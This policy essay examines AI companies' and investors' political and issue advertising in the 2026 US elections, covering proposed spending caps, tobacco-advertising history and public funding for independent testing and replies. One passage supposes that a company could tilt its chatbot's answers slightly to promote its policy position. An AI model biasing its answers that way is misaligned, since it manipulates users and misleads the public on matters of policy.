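Money does buy attention. Build American AI's sign-up advertisements had 10 to 12 million views by early March, at about five cents per view.

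It is less clear that this attention changed people's beliefs, since AI seems to have lost support while the industry was spending. Fortune reported that 57% of voters in a March NBC News poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A Heatmap News poll found that Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points in a year, according to Common Dreams. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. These polls don't prove that the advertising failed, because opinion might have fallen further without it.

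The election results are a poor test too. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whom American Mission had supported with more than $2 million. But Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a wave that large defeats candidates regardless of who pays for their advertising.

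Field experiments are more useful because campaigns reach some voters and leave out others at random. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 of them, covering canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. Campaigns had some effect in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. In a later study of the 2020 presidential race, Broockman and Kalla found that information about Joe Biden moved voters more than information about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew better.

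AI policy is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, because the parties haven't taken settled sides and most people know little about the details. Advertisements about AI may therefore be more persuasive than a super PAC's generic praise for a candidate. If so, Build American AI's $50 million matters more to public understanding than the larger sum Leading the Future has raised for elections.

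The claim that one side has far more money was mostly false in the 2026 elections. Supporters of stricter rules outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one in Manhattan, and the highest published totals put them slightly ahead nationally. A stronger argument for limits is that people and companies with AI fortunes paid for much of both sides' networks, and neither network's stated aims include stopping the development of more capable models. The non-profits that sued five AI companies in November want to stop it, but they had nothing comparable to spend. A cap would reduce both networks' advertising, but it wouldn't give those groups money for their own.

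### What a cap would have removed

Recorded spending shows what the $5 million annual cap on each frontier developer's policy advertising would have done in 2026 if it had been in force and had also covered gifts to political groups.

| Money in 2026 | Whose money | What the cap would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | Company | $5M of $40M |
| Meta's planned spending on state races | Company | $5M of $65M |
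| Gifts to Leading the Future from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Personal | All $75M |
| Other gifts to Public First Action | Unknown | All of roughly $60M, unless a developer gave more than $5M |

As far as anyone can tell, the cap wouldn't have removed any of the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on the Bores race. It would have removed $35 million that Anthropic had reserved for public education. That may not have been a great loss, because the messages Public First Action counted as education included one telling New Jersey voters that they needed leaders like Josh Gottheimer. But a rule meant to improve public information would have left nearly all the election advertising in place and cut one of the few large sums that a donor had set aside for informing people.

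A limit on every outside group, like Britain's, would have removed far more spending. If each group could have spent only about £760,000 nationwide, most of the $27 million that AI-linked groups spent in Manhattan would have been barred, along with most of Bloomberg's contribution. Voters would have seen fewer advertisements about Palantir and Bankman-Fried, and less of the campaign's only sustained paid argument about an AI safety law.

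Neither version would have restricted Anthropic's risk report, METR's reviews or Hugging Face's account of the July attack. Most of what the public learned about frontier risk in 2026 came from documents like these and from journalists who read them, so a cap would have done little to change that knowledge. It would mainly have affected how often people thought about AI.

### Research on spending and knowledge

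John Coleman and Paul Manna (2000) studied political spending by looking at what voters know, rather than at who wins, as most researchers do. They matched surveys of voters in the 1994 and 1996 US House elections with records of candidates' spending. Where candidates spent more, people knew more about them, such as who they were and where they stood politically. Higher spending didn't seem to reduce trust in government or interest in politics, contrary to what critics of campaign money had feared.

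Their study compares districts, and close races attract news coverage as well as money, so some of the extra knowledge may have come from the news. It also covers a kind of knowledge that advertising spreads well. A candidate wants voters to know her name and has no reason to misstate it, whereas a company may want voters to believe something false about its model.

The best studies of spending limits measured competition and election results, not what the public knew. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and colleagues (2022) studied Brazil, which capped spending in mayoral elections from 2016 using a formula that set tighter caps in some towns than in others. Where the limits were stricter, more candidates ran, candidates were less wealthy on average, and sitting mayors were less likely to be reelected.

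Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) reached similar conclusions about Britain. He collected records on more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019 and studied changes in the spending limit that affected only some constituencies. When the limit rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer candidates stood, elections became less competitive, and sitting members gained a larger advantage.

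These findings are a good argument for limits on candidates' spending. A wider choice of candidates might leave voters better informed, because more people would be making arguments, or worse informed, because each could afford to reach fewer voters. Neither study can show which. The debate on frontier risk also has no obvious equivalent of a new candidate. A cap on OpenAI's advertising might encourage small groups to speak up if they now feel drowned out, but they would still have to find the money to do so. No published study seems to have tested whether limits on issue advertising change what people know about the issue.

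### Cigarettes and the right of reply

The closest comparison between answering an industry's advertising and banning it comes from American television. A lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained that a New York station was broadcasting cigarette commercials without giving time to the other side. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the fairness doctrine applied, and that stations carrying the commercials had to give significant time to warnings about smoking. It suggested roughly one warning for every three commercials. In one of the best-known warnings, the actor William Talman, who was dying of lung cancer, urged viewers to quit.

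Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to give free time to warnings about smoking, and most of the warnings disappeared too. The tobacco companies had offered in 1969 to leave broadcasting voluntarily if Congress protected them from antitrust lawsuits, which suggests they didn't expect to lose much.

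Americans bought about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967. The figure fell to about 3,985 in 1970, while the warnings were on air, and rose to about 4,150 by 1973. James Hamilton (1972) used several decades of sales data to separate the effects of commercials, warnings, prices and health news. He estimated that the warnings, which Congress had removed along with the commercials, had reduced smoking several times as much as the industry's advertising had increased it.

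Later work partly supports him. Eugene Lewit, Douglas Coate and Michael Grossman (1981) found that the share of teenagers who smoked was about three percentage points lower while the warnings ran than just before. But the warnings ran for only three and a half years in one country, and the US Surgeon General's 1964 report had already begun to change people's minds, so any estimate is uncertain.

Research on advertising bans also gives spending limits some support. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and concluded that banning tobacco advertising in all media reduced smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies moved their money into print, billboards and promotions. Their spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to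 $252 million in 1971, but by 1975 it was $491 million, roughly its old level after inflation.

This history counts against a cap on AI companies' advertising if the cap also removes the replies. A cap could have done that in Manhattan, where Leading the Future's attack on Bores attracted more than twice as much money in his defence. A cap on issue advertising might work better if it covered every medium, but for AI companies that would have to include their own chatbots.

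The comparison with smoking warnings has two weaknesses, though. First, the studies measured how much people smoked, which is only a rough guide to what they knew. Second, the people who wrote the warnings could draw on published medical research that doctors largely agreed about. The companies that train frontier models hold the strongest evidence about them, and experts disagree about what it means, so a critic with free airtime could easily exaggerate the danger.

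### Rich individuals, lost warnings and owned channels

A limit on companies may send the money through individuals instead. Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan made the general argument in 1999, comparing political money to water that always finds somewhere to go. Hawaii's and Montana's new laws exempt individuals, and Leading the Future already depends on personal gifts. Individuals could spend much more. *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma 2026) puts Elon Musk's spending on the midterms at $446 million, about twice what the two AI networks together said they had raised. Musk was trying to elect Republicans, but he also runs SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, and a cap on SpaceX would not have limited his own spending.

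If company spending were capped, executives would not replace every dollar with personal gifts, because individuals face pressure too, as Greg Brockman did over his second gift. The public can even learn more when a named person gives to a super PAC instead of a company giving to a secretive non-profit. But executives can also give to non-profits in secret. A founder who owns one percent of a company worth close to $1 trillion has a stake worth close to $10 billion, and could replace all of Anthropic's gifts without much difficulty. A cap on companies would probably make the sources of AI advertising harder to trace unless non-profits also had to name their large donors.

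Another objection is that a cap would silence companies that urge caution. In 2026 the $5 million cap would have cost Anthropic's side of the debate $35 million. It would also have cut $60 million from the planned spending of Meta, whose super PACs aim partly to resist state regulation of AI. Investors who want light regulation could replace the lost money themselves, and so could wealthy donors who want strict rules. It isn't obvious which side would recover faster.

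The loss also depends on how informative paid warnings are. As the earlier example showed, people learn far more from a warning by a company that tends to play risk down than from one by a company that tends to play it up. Companies usually use risk reports and incident disclosures, rather than advertisements, to admit dangers they would prefer to play down, as Anthropic did when it revealed the gap in its filters. A cap that exempted a company's own reports and interviews would therefore leave the most informative warnings unrestricted. Such a cap would be difficult to draft, because a company can pay to promote a report that ends by calling for a new law, and an official would have to decide whether that counts as advertising.

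A cap also favours companies that can reach the public through their own products. Google and Meta can reach more people through their services than any rival could with a few million dollars of advertising, and several developers have popular chatbots. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, with the faces of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the message led to about 340,000 extra votes. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth, the company added a feature named after him to its app, showing customers how few cars they could expect under the limit. The city dropped the plan within days.

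Lawmakers could answer this objection by counting messages on a company's own service toward the limit, at the price an outsider would have paid for them. That would work for a banner in an app, but nobody could calculate a price for a slight bias in a chatbot's answers. Rules that let outsiders test chatbots would address the problem more directly than a spending limit could.

### Paying for independent replies

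Governments could also fund more speech. A levy of 0.1% on an AI company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, as much as Build American AI held in August. Independent scientists and public interest groups could spend it on testing models and explaining the results, including to people who don't read safety reports.

Tobacco again offers the best evidence. The 1998 settlement paid for a foundation that launched "truth", a national campaign aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) found that youth smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and attributed about 22% of the fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The researchers included the foundation's president, who had an interest in the result, but they used a sensible method, comparing areas where the campaign aired more and less heavily.

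Who controls the message seems to matter. Philip Morris ran its own campaign at about the same time, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." An earlier study by Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris campaign felt more favourable towards tobacco companies. The educational work that Anthropic funds through Public First Action differs in that the company doesn't write the advertisements. But a fund for replies should be as independent of the developers as possible, even if they pay for it.

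Britain already funds both sides of referendum campaigns. The Electoral Commission, an independent regulator, picks a lead campaign for each side, and each can claim up to £600,000 in public money along with free postage and television time. This helps both sides reach the public but doesn't ensure that their claims are accurate. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the official Leave campaign said that membership cost £350 million a week, a figure that left out Britain's rebate. Shortly before the vote, an Ipsos MORI poll found that nearly half the public believed it.

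Oregon tries to give voters information that neither side of a campaign controls. Since 2010 it has at times convened about two dozen randomly selected voters to spend several days questioning advocates and experts about a ballot measure. The state prints their one-page statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters. John Gastil and colleagues have found that people who read the statements know more about the measures. A similar panel could question developers, critics and evaluators about frontier risk. It would cost far less than an advertising campaign, but it would inform only the people who read its statement.

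American law allows public funding more readily than a spending cap. *Buckley* permits public money for candidates who choose to take it. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates extra money whenever their opponents or outside groups spent more, because it penalised the other side for speaking. A fund that paid out more each time OpenAI bought an advertisement would probably be struck down for the same reason, so grant amounts would have to be set in advance.

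A levy on developers carries another legal risk. In 2001 the Court ruled that the government couldn't make mushroom growers pay for joint advertising that some of them opposed. Four years later it upheld a similar charge on cattle farmers because the government controlled the advertisements, which made the message its own. AI companies could argue that a levy forces them to pay for their critics' speech, and they would have a good case if the money went to private groups. Congress could avoid the problem by using general taxation, but would then have to find the money in every budget.

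Political control is the larger worry. An administration that thinks warnings about AI are fear-mongering could give the grants to groups that agree, and the next administration could fund their opponents. The fund would need an independent board with long, staggered terms, and published criteria for who gets money. It should give testing priority over publicity, because a campaign group with $10 million but no access to a frontier model can only argue about it. METR could correct Anthropic's report because it had worked inside the company.
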